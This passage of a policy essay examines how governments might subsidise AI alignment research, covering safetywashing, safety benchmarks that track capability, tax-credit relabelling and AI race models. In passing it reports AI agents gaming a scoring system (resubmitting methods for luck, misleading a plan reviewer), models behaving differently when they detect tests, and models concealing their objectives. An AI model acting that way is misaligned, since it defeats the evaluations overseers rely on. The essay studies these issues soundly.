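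AE Studio chose the papers to show that alignment research can pay for itself, so it makes sense to include methods that customers will value. But this makes the list a poor guide for a subsidy, because companies already have a commercial motive to adopt most of the methods on it.

### Safetywashing

In 2022 alignment researchers took up the word "safetywashing" for capabilities work, or work of no safety value, presented as progress in safety. An early example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every kind of software and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. People in AI ethics seem to have been talking about safetywashing by 2018. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which environmentalists use when a company makes itself look greener than it is. Jay Westerveld used that term in the 1980s for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of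 the environment while saving on laundry.

Safetywashing doesn't require dishonesty. Hotels do save water when guests reuse towels, and RLHF did make chatbots less toxic. Safetywashing is also harder to prove than greenwashing, because researchers disagree about what makes AI safe, while a hotel can measure the water it saves. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore only mean that the accuser has different priorities. For example, a researcher who works on racial bias because it harms people now, and who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, isn't pretending to do safety research.

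Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. Companies want good publicity, so they report safety scores that rise whenever their models become more capable. Researchers describe ordinary work in terms of safety to win grants, and a new subsidy would make this more tempting.

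Their example of a misleading score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions describe two people without saying which of them did something wrong, so a model that picks one is probably relying on a stereotype. Other questions, included for comparison, give the answer in the text and mostly test reading. Scores on these comparison questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with general capability, yet Google DeepMind has used them to measure safety.

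### Comparing safety scores with capability

To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models in three steps.

First, they collected each model's scores on the safety benchmarks and on twelve capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each capability benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

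Second, they used principal component analysis to combine the twelve capability scores into one. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. That sum, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, and −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen.

Third, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

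ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the first and second models swap places, and so do the fourth and fifth. Four models are then one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1 and opposite rankings −1. Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80 percent.

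They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models. The results were mostly similar.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Logic questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
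| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers in conversation, marked by another model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions; used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resistance to attempts to get around safety training | −28.4% to −42.8% |
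| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score on every benchmark in the table means a safer model. More capable models therefore did worse on sycophancy and on the last test, which is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

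Ren and colleagues use two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, to represent alignment with human preferences. Some of the best base models, which have had no training as chatbots, outscored many chat models on MT-Bench, so a developer could evidently do well on it without much alignment work.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the alignment scores track capability closely even by the standards of capability tests. But the 67.5 percent is a correlation between individual benchmarks, whereas the table shows each benchmark's correlation with a combined score, which is less noisy. If the combined score captures 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about 84 percent with it (the square root of 0.708). By that stricter standard, MT-Bench is slightly less closely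 tied to capability than a typical capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena is much less so. Users mostly prefer more capable models, but capability explains only about 39 percent of the variation in the Arena rankings (0.621 squared).

The table also shows why an assessor cannot rely on topic to tell safety research from capabilities research. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure robustness, but greater capability raises scores only on ANLI. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS mostly tests whether a model recognises right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but warn readers not to trust it without measuring.

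### What a correlation can and cannot prove

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. It is good if models stop repeating common misconceptions, whatever the cause. But the correlation suggests that this problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should probably spend their time on problems that won't. That is a reason to give less public money to work on problems like this one, and Ren and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

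A benchmark can also be misleading for comparing different models but useful for comparing two versions of the same one. Calibration is a good example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, it is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

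Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time but its stated confidence is 99 percent, while model B is right 60 percent of the time and its stated confidence is 60 percent.

| | Calibration error, squared | Remaining term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Model A gets a better Brier score than model B because it is more accurate, even though A's confidence is too high and B's is exactly right. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5 percent with the Brier score and 20.1 percent with calibration error. But if a researcher recalibrates one model without changing its answers, the part of the Brier score that doesn't measure calibration stays the same, so the score measures the improvement properly.

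The finding on scalable oversight has a similar limit. Ren and colleagues show that more capable models answer more GPQA questions correctly. They may be right that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers, but GPQA's creators wanted to study how people can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. An experiment on this would measure how much better people judge the system's answers with a new method than without it. A model's own GPQA score can't show whether the method works.

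A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that marked models as safe or unsafe by tossing a coin would also have a correlation with capability close to zero. A strongly negative correlation makes it hard to raise a safety score by making a model more capable, but a company could still raise it by making the model less capable. For example, a model that knows no biology gets an excellent score on WMDP. A useful safety method would remove only the dangerous knowledge, so an assessor also needs a capability score to check that the rest remains.

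Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research. They measured benchmarks, and a problem can be real even if its benchmark is poor. They concede that if the dangerous cases persist in more capable models, as theorists expect, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. They also left out interpretability and the detection of trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. Their method therefore can't yet classify some of the research that a funder would most want to subsidise.

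### The same problem with AI agents

The models in that study mostly answered questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe.

How closely R-Judge results track capability depends on the metric. Across the same models and answers, balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records correctly called safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. A company that wanted to present its progress on R-Judge as independent of capability could report specificity, and a critic could dispute this by reporting balanced accuracy.

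The benchmark's official measure, called F1, has a worse fault. It combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

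Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of them it completes. The score doesn't account for whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models, 0.89, but was one of the weakest on science questions. The score alone can't show how much of that result was due to good behaviour rather than incompetence.

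Some patterns disappeared when Wang and colleagues added models. With seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to have low specificity on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between avoiding harm and recognising harmless behaviour. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a correlation that strong can easily arise by chance in a small sample. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. Even 20 or 26 models is a small sample, particularly when several come from the same developer.

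The audit supports the view that more capable models aren't safer in every respect. Models with higher combined scores for knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44).

The two studies cover older models, and whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may once have done so, before better models learned to answer its questions. A government that wrote a list of approved benchmarks into law would soon be rewarding ordinary gains in capability.

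Even an up-to-date list would cover only part of the problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for known risks. Just two look for dangers that nobody had foreseen. Most of the 210 reduce safety to a pass rate, which is a poor measure of how much harm a model would do. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate. Because people make hate requests more often, Yu and colleagues estimate that in ordinary use the model would answer them about six times as often as self-harm requests.

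Using several benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks often duplicate one another. A company that improved on five similar tests might therefore have made progress on only one problem. The paper also points out that models may change their behaviour when they detect a test.

### Whether experts can judge a proposal

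Funders have to decide on most research before there are any scores. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models judge safety research from a written proposal. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme into 45 research questions, and then to write three new proposals for each question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each set of three, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

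Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only cases where the researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time.

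The 77 percent figure therefore applies to clear cases after a conversation, and a grant committee will also receive unclear ones. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had simply misread the proposal. But more careful reading wouldn't resolve the 23 percent that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21 percent that came from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

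AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and the weakest about 41 percent. Changing the order of the two proposals could move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the weakest result may be no worse than guessing. There is no sign yet that a tax authority could rely on a model to make these judgments.

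The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their ratings and the models had not. One author agreed that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their ratings. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a proper review panel might also do better.

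AI models do much better when an experiment produces a score. For *TasteVal* (2026), P-Zero Research gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much experimental computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing of the best human attempt, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. The contrast with *TASTE* matters for subsidies because, if funders prefer projects whose results they can measure, they will tend to choose work that AI can already do cheaply and neglect questions such as whether a model is hiding its aims.

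All the proposals in *TASTE* were meant to be safety research, so the experiment didn't test whether experts can separate safety from capabilities. The benchmark itself is hard to classify, and Anthropic and a critic could sincerely disagree about whether it counts as safety research. One forum reader said that it sounded almost the same as a test of general research judgement, which Anthropic could then train its models to pass. The author replied that nobody knows how much an improvement in judging safety proposals would carry over to capabilities research, and conceded that the method could help both but expected safety researchers to use it more.

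### What an outside assessor can classify

An assessor can recognise capabilities work fairly easily when the only gain is in mathematics, coding, planning or cost. The four reasoning papers on AE Studio's list are examples. Evidence that the clearer reasoning helps a monitor catch dangerous plans more often, for example, could support a case for giving them public money.

Safety work that has almost no use in a product is also easy to recognise. For example, researchers might plant a hidden aim in a model to see whether auditors can detect it, or test whether a model behaves differently when it has no sign of being watched. Removing knowledge of biological weapons and defending a model against jailbreaks are reasonably clear cases too, because an assessor can test the model before and after the change and check that it has kept its other abilities. Customers will pay for some jailbreak defences,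 so a government may still decide not to subsidise all of them.

RLHF, scalable oversight and work on factual accuracy can improve safety, capability or both, and a funder can't tell which from a project's label. The funder could agree with the company on one measure of safety and one of capability before the research starts, test the same model on both, and hold back part of the money until the results are in. Choosing the measures in advance would stop the company from picking whichever version of the R-Judge safety benchmark suited it. This would work better for large experiments with a clear result than for early research, where an idea can be worth trying even if it fails.

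Interpretability and alignment theory often have no accepted measure, so an expert has to read and judge each proposal. UK AISI could do that for the roughly 800 applications to its Alignment Project. To administer a tax credit that included these fields, a tax office that sees only a company's accounts would have to rely on outside reviewers or the company's own description of its work.

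## Whether companies would relabel ordinary work to collect the money

When a tax office has to rely on a company's own description of its research, the company has a reason to describe more of it as safety research. Governments have subsidised ordinary research for decades, and evidence from those subsidies in China and Britain suggests that some companies would do this. In Britain, though, only a small part of the bad claims is outright fraud.

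Suppose a 25 percent credit for safety research becomes law, and a developer claims it on three projects of $10 million each. The first team was already training a model to check its own reasoning so that it would write better software. The company now calls this oversight research, but the work has not changed. The second team is trying to stop the model from inventing facts. This is safety research on most definitions, but the company had approved the budget before anyone proposed the credit. The third project aims to make the model more reliable with patient records. It is new and would not go ahead without the credit, but the company chose it over a study of whether its models hide their aims because it will help sell the model to hospitals.

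Each project earns the company $2.5 million. The company relabelled the reasoning project, so the public gets no additional safety research for its money. The work on invented facts is real, but the company would have done it without the credit. The hospital project is real and new, though the public might have gained much more from the study of hidden aims. An inspector could reject only the reasoning project, because what the company says about the other two is true.

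### A tax threshold in China

The best measurement of relabelling comes from China's InnoCom programme, which taxes approved high-technology companies at 15 percent. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied the programme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

To qualify for the lower tax rate, a company had to spend a minimum share of its revenue on research. From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for those with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million). The normal tax rate was 25 percent. A company with a billion yuan in sales and 100 million in profit could therefore save about 10 million in tax by raising its reported research spending from 29 million to 30 million.

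Companies' reported research spending clustered just above the minimum for their size. Some of the extra research was real, but many companies had apparently moved costs such as office salaries and business travel to the research line of their accounts. Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, and the rest of those expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold. Among large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify.

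Chen and colleagues then modelled a company that can reach the threshold by doing more research or by relabelling other costs and risking punishment. After fitting the model to the tax records, they estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled on average. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the 10th percentile of companies to 42.3 percent at the 90th, and companies with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. Small exaggerations cost companies little, but the cost rose steeply for larger ones. Part of the drop in other expenses could reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of resources towards research, but assuming that these explained a quarter of the drop barely changed the main results.

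Doubling genuine research raised a company's productivity by 9 percent. The programme may have been worthwhile despite the waste. Chen and colleagues estimate that it breaks even for the country if doubling research at all companies raises each one's productivity by a further 6.9 percent as knowledge spreads. They cite other studies that put this effect at about 20 percent.

Economists usually prefer a credit to a threshold because a credit rewards every extra dollar of research and doesn't jump at a cutoff. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an American-style credit was a much cheaper way to get more research if no companies relabelled. With 24 percent relabelling, it cost more than the threshold (4.1 against 2.5, measured as lost tax relative to extra genuine research). The two cost the same at a relabelling rate of 13.85 percent. The threshold does better when relabelling is common because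 fewer companies apply for a special status than would claim a credit, so inspectors can examine each one more closely.

That advantage would matter less for AI safety. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government could examine every large claim under either design. A threshold would also have little effect on developers far below it, and developers just short of it would be strongly tempted to relabel one more project.

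### Random checks in Britain

HMRC, the British tax authority, checked a random sample of small and medium-sized companies' claims for 2021–22. Its *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that error and fraud accounted for 25.8 percent of the money in the companies' scheme, and that 30 percent of the claims involved no qualifying research. Inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Many of the other companies had probably misunderstood the rules or trusted a bad adviser. In a hypothetical example from HMRC, an agent persuades a small restaurant to claim £4,000 for developing recipes and keeps £1,600 of it.

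The authority estimated error and fraud in the small-company scheme at 5.5 percent for 2020–21, but its first random sample of claims raised the estimate to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). A new credit for safety research could likewise appear to have little error or fraud for years simply because nobody had checked a random sample of claims.

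HMRC has since tightened the rules and increased the staff who check these claims from about 100 to more than 500. In its 2025–26 accounts, it estimates that error and fraud made up 6.4 percent of all research relief for 2023–24, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. Its illustrative estimate for large companies in 2025–26 is 1.3 percent. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on the accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research relief.

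The 1.3 percent rate for large companies may understate how much relabeling an alignment subsidy would attract, even though frontier developers have lawyers, auditors and reputations to protect. British inspectors have to tell scientific research from work like the restaurant's recipes, which is easier than telling one kind of machine-learning research from another. The 1.3 percent also excludes research that companies would have done without the relief, because they may legally claim for it.

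### What a genuine dollar costs

A 25 percent credit on $100 million of reported new safety work costs taxpayers $25 million. If 24.2 percent of that work is relabelled ordinary work, $75.8 million is genuine, and each dollar of genuine safety work costs taxpayers about 33 cents. If companies would have done half of the genuine work without the credit, the credit has produced $37.9 million of new research, at about 66 cents per dollar.

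| Share relabelled | Genuine safety work | Public cost per genuine dollar | New safety work, if half would have happened anyway | Public cost per new dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (British estimate for large companies) | $98.7 million | 25 cents | $49.4 million | 51 cents |
| 24.2% (Chinese average) | $75.8 million | 33 cents | $37.9 million | 66 cents |
| 42.3% (Chinese 90th percentile) | $57.7 million | 43 cents | $28.9 million | 87 cents |

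These rates come from other settings. The Chinese figures describe manufacturers reporting research of every kind, and nobody has measured relabelling in AI safety. The assumption that companies would have done half the work anyway has no data behind it, but it affects the cost of new research more than the choice between the first two rows does. Moving from the British rate to the Chinese average raises that cost by about 30 percent, while this assumption doubles it. Legislators who want value for money should therefore worry about paying for genuine research that companies would have done anyway at least as much as about false claims.

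Companies also add to the cost by choosing projects for commercial reasons. If only half of the $37.9 million went to problems that customers can't see, each dollar of that research would cost the public $1.32. This could still be a bargain if the research resembled the earlier $10 million project that was worth $100 million to the public, but most research projects don't return ten times their cost.

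### Would it be irrational to cheat?

Arbel accepts that companies might pass off capabilities work as safety research, and he and Eyal-Cohen propose attestation and audits to prevent it. But he doubts that companies would go to much trouble to exploit a safety credit. He thinks their incentives to invest in capabilities "are already saturated", so scheming to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense, especially if discovery would damage their reputation.

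Developers probably wouldn't divert money meant for safety to other work. A developer that can raise billions of dollars doesn't need to take $10 million from its safety team to pay for a training run, and doing so would look terrible if an employee told a reporter.

However, a company can relabel work without diverting any staff or money. Suppose a developer already spends $400 million a year on making its models reason better. If it describes $40 million of this as research on overseeing AI, a 25 percent credit pays it $10 million for changing a description in its tax return. The company profits even if it doesn't want to spend more on capabilities, because its owners can keep the money. If its incentives to invest in capabilities really are saturated, it will also have a lot of capabilities work to relabel.

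Concern for reputation is a better defence against relabelling, but it mainly deters flagrant cases. Experts can disagree about whether research on a model's reasoning is safety research, so a company accused of renaming it could credibly defend the label. Small exaggerations also cost companies the least in China. I expect developers would relabel borderline work much more often than they would invent a safety programme.

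Arbel would add rewards that he thinks are harder to manipulate, such as a public leaderboard for companies that solve safety problems. A leaderboard would help if it measured safety, but on many of today's safety benchmarks a company could raise its score just by building a more capable model.

### Ways to prevent it

Most remedies deal with only one or two of the three failures.

| Remedy | Renamed work | Work that would have happened anyway | Projects chosen for commercial value |
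|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Discouraged if the work is a valuable secret | Still paid for | Slightly discouraged, since rivals can use the results |
| Spending baseline | May be encouraged | Partly excluded | No effect |
| Expert audit | Clear cases caught | Still paid for | No effect, unless auditors also rank projects |
| Repayment with a penalty | Discouraged if detection is likely | Still paid for | No effect |
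| Grants to outside bodies | Less common | Less common | Less common |
| Payment for results | Label no longer matters | Still paid for | Encouraged if the results are easy to sell |

Haykel expects publication to give outsiders an easy way to judge whether a credit is producing meaningful research. The duty to publish would also discourage companies from relabeling work they want to keep from rivals, as it would under a compulsory minimum of safety research, because 25 percent of the cost is poor compensation for revealing a secret training method. But a company could safely relabel work it already planned to publish, and it could use the permitted security redactions to remove the details that showed what the work was for.

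A spending baseline keeps a company from collecting on its whole existing programme, but renaming ordinary work is the easiest way to show an increase. Suppose a company raises its genuine safety research from $100 million to $102 million, then adds enough renamed work to make up 24 percent of the $134 million it reports. A 25 percent credit on the increase costs the public about $8.6 million, or more than $4 for each dollar of new research. The credit in Chen and colleagues' simulation also became expensive because companies relabelled a good deal of work and did very little extra research.

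The government can limit relabeling by making companies recalculate earlier years under the same definition, so that if they count a project as safety research this year, their past spending on it also goes into the baseline. American law already requires this consistency for the ordinary research credit. The rule would not stop a company from calling a new capabilities project safety research from the start.

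Expert audits can catch some of those projects, but they are slow. In 2023–24 HMRC opened checks on 9,700 claims, not counting those handled by its large-business teams. A check took 246 days on average, and 77 percent of them led to a correction. A small alignment company waiting eight months for its money might have to lay off researchers. *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey of small and medium-sized companies. The survey can't show that the crackdown caused the cuts, and some of the spending may never have been research. The number of claims fell by 17 percent in 2024–25 (Ingham, 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*), although the total relief claimed rose by 5 percent to £8.2 billion.

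Making a company repay a false claim doesn't deter it, because a company that is caught only ends up where it started. Suppose renaming ordinary work earns $10 million and inspectors catch one offender in five. With repayment alone, the company keeps $8 million on average, and the government would have to add a $40 million penalty to wipe out that gain. If inspectors examined every claim and caught half the offenders, a $10 million penalty would be enough. But large penalties would be hardest to impose where experts dispute the definition, which is also where renaming is easiest. HMRC imposes penalties only for carelessness or deliberate errors, and an American court would probably also hesitate to punish a company over a disputed definition.

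Grants to outside organizations avoid much of the problem. A non-profit that does only alignment research has no product work to relabel, and the funder can choose a question that no company would pay to answer. Some outsiders will still relabel ordinary work. A university group, for example, might add a paragraph about safety to a proposal for ordinary machine-learning research. Private donors may also move their money elsewhere once the government pays, so the grant would add less research than it seems to.

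### Paying for measured results

If a government paid for results, it wouldn't need to decide what a project was really for. It could, for example, promise to pay any developer that made its model deceive users less often, and let the developer choose the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how well this could work when someone can measure the failure, and how cheap the work may become.

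They gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small, freely downloadable models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score.

The scoring rules would make a good starting point for a contract. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

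(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 would therefore score one half. The researchers used a geometric mean to combine three to five tests for each failure, which multiplies the shares and takes the root. A method that scored one half on two tests and zero on a third would score zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it one third. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

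The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with AI safety experience, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

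The researchers confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. A company with millions of dollars at stake would have the same temptations, so a contract should limit the number of entries and keep the final test secret.

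Governments would find it difficult to set the price. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing for training. If a government offered $5 million for a large drop in sycophancy because a team of people would cost that much, almost all of it could be profit. Larger commercial models will cost more to fix, but perhaps not much more. In a separate trial, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65 percent in a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Developers also have commercial reasons to fix several of these failures already, so much of the money would pay for work they would have done anyway.

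### Failures that nobody can score

The failures that people can measure may not be the most dangerous ones. Researchers usually write a test for a failure after seeing it often enough to know what to look for, and a developer that sees it often has a chance to fix it before release. Tests, like individual customers, can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks.

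Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would want to know before relying on them.

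*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents doing research that people can't easily check might produce a persuasive case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This would be worse than finding no way to align the model, because a developer whose agents find nothing at least knows that it has no solution. A government that paid for convincing evidence of safety would pay the full amount for the flawed case.

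The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job includes important tasks that nobody can measure, a fixed wage can work better than a bonus for the measurable tasks, because the bonus draws effort away from the others. For alignment, this favours paying by results for work on narrow, well-understood failures, at prices that assume AI will do most of the work. A study of whether models hide their aims would need a grant, and the funder would have to accept that the study may find nothing.

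## What subsidies and penalties do to companies in a race

A grant or tax credit that gets one developer to do more alignment work also affects its rivals. They may feel able to slow down, or they may fall behind and drop their own precautions to catch up. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of AI races to work out when each response is likely. Nobody has tested these models on real AI companies, and most of their numbers are assumptions, so they can show how a subsidy might backfire but not how often it would.

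### When computing gets cheaper for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. If a company spends Xp on performance, its performance is

p = B × Xp^β.

If it spends Xs on safety, its safety is

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly the results grow as computing increases. The trade-off parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

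A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the companies' total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. In the main version, any company can cause a disaster, and if one does, no company gets the prize and each suffers a further loss.

If every company doubles both kinds of computing, each company's safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). In the table, α and β are both 0.5, so results grow with the square root of computing, and two companies each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

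| Trade-off parameter θ | Safety is multiplied by | Chance that one company avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 86.4% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% | 83.6% |

Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are identical, more expensive computing raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 in this example. If θ is 2, a general subsidy for data centres would make a disaster more likely, and a tax on computing would make it less likely, even though the tax doesn't favour alignment research.

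Nobody knows the true value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models scaled similarly with the models' size, which suggests that cheaper computing could sometimes help. But making a chatbot polite is an easy case of alignment. According to Anthropic's filing, models have since become better at concealing their objectives and getting around safety techniques, so θ is probably higher for the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

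### A discount for one company

In this model, a government can reduce safety by giving cheap computing only to the most careful company.

Falling behind makes performance more tempting relative to safety, because improving performance by 1 percent raises a company's chance of winning by a larger proportion when that chance is low. If the chance is q, it rises by about (1 − q) percent. That is 0.9 percent for a company with a 10 percent chance of winning, 0.5 percent for one with an even chance, and 0.1 percent for one with a 90 percent chance.

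A company can also gain performance by giving up relatively little safety. Suppose θ is 1 and a company divides its computing equally between performance and safety. If it shifts to 80 percent for performance and 20 percent for safety, its performance rises by 26 percent and its odds of avoiding disaster halve. If those odds were originally 10 to 1, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 91 percent to 83 percent.

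Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the less careful company in a race is often the safer choice, if "careful" means expecting a disaster to do more harm. When the more careful company gets a modest subsidy, its rival responds by doing less safety work. The careful company may be unable to make up for this with its own safety work, since the rival can cause a disaster by itself. If the less careful company gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure, and the careful one still won't sacrifice much safety to compete. If "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the more careful company is better when its rival thinks safety is almost free and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

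A very large discount has the opposite effect from a modest one. Once the rival effectively can't compete, the subsidised company can stop racing and spend its cheap computing on safety. As its price of computing approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. This result depends on the prize being a fixed size. A company that earned more by finishing sooner would keep hurrying even without competition. The government would also have to choose a monopolist, and it might choose badly. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concedes that the finding is of little use to anyone who can't afford an enormous subsidy.

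These results are numerical. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them, so the claims are robust but have not been proved in general.

The discount in the model also covers all computing, whereas the proposed tax credits cover only safety research. A credit is therefore most likely to backfire when companies claim it for other work that they relabel as safety research, because it is then in effect a discount on everything they do.

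### Paying for certified safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager then compared three more targeted measures, which Jensen describes in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*: a discount on safety research alone, a discount on all of a company's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a minimum level of safety, and a penalty for failing to meet that level. All three do better than a general discount on computing, but the certified discount and the penalty raise safety considerably more than the discount on safety research, and at lower cost. A plausible reason is that a company with a discount on safety research can still choose any level of safety, whereas the other two give it a strong reason to reach the minimum.

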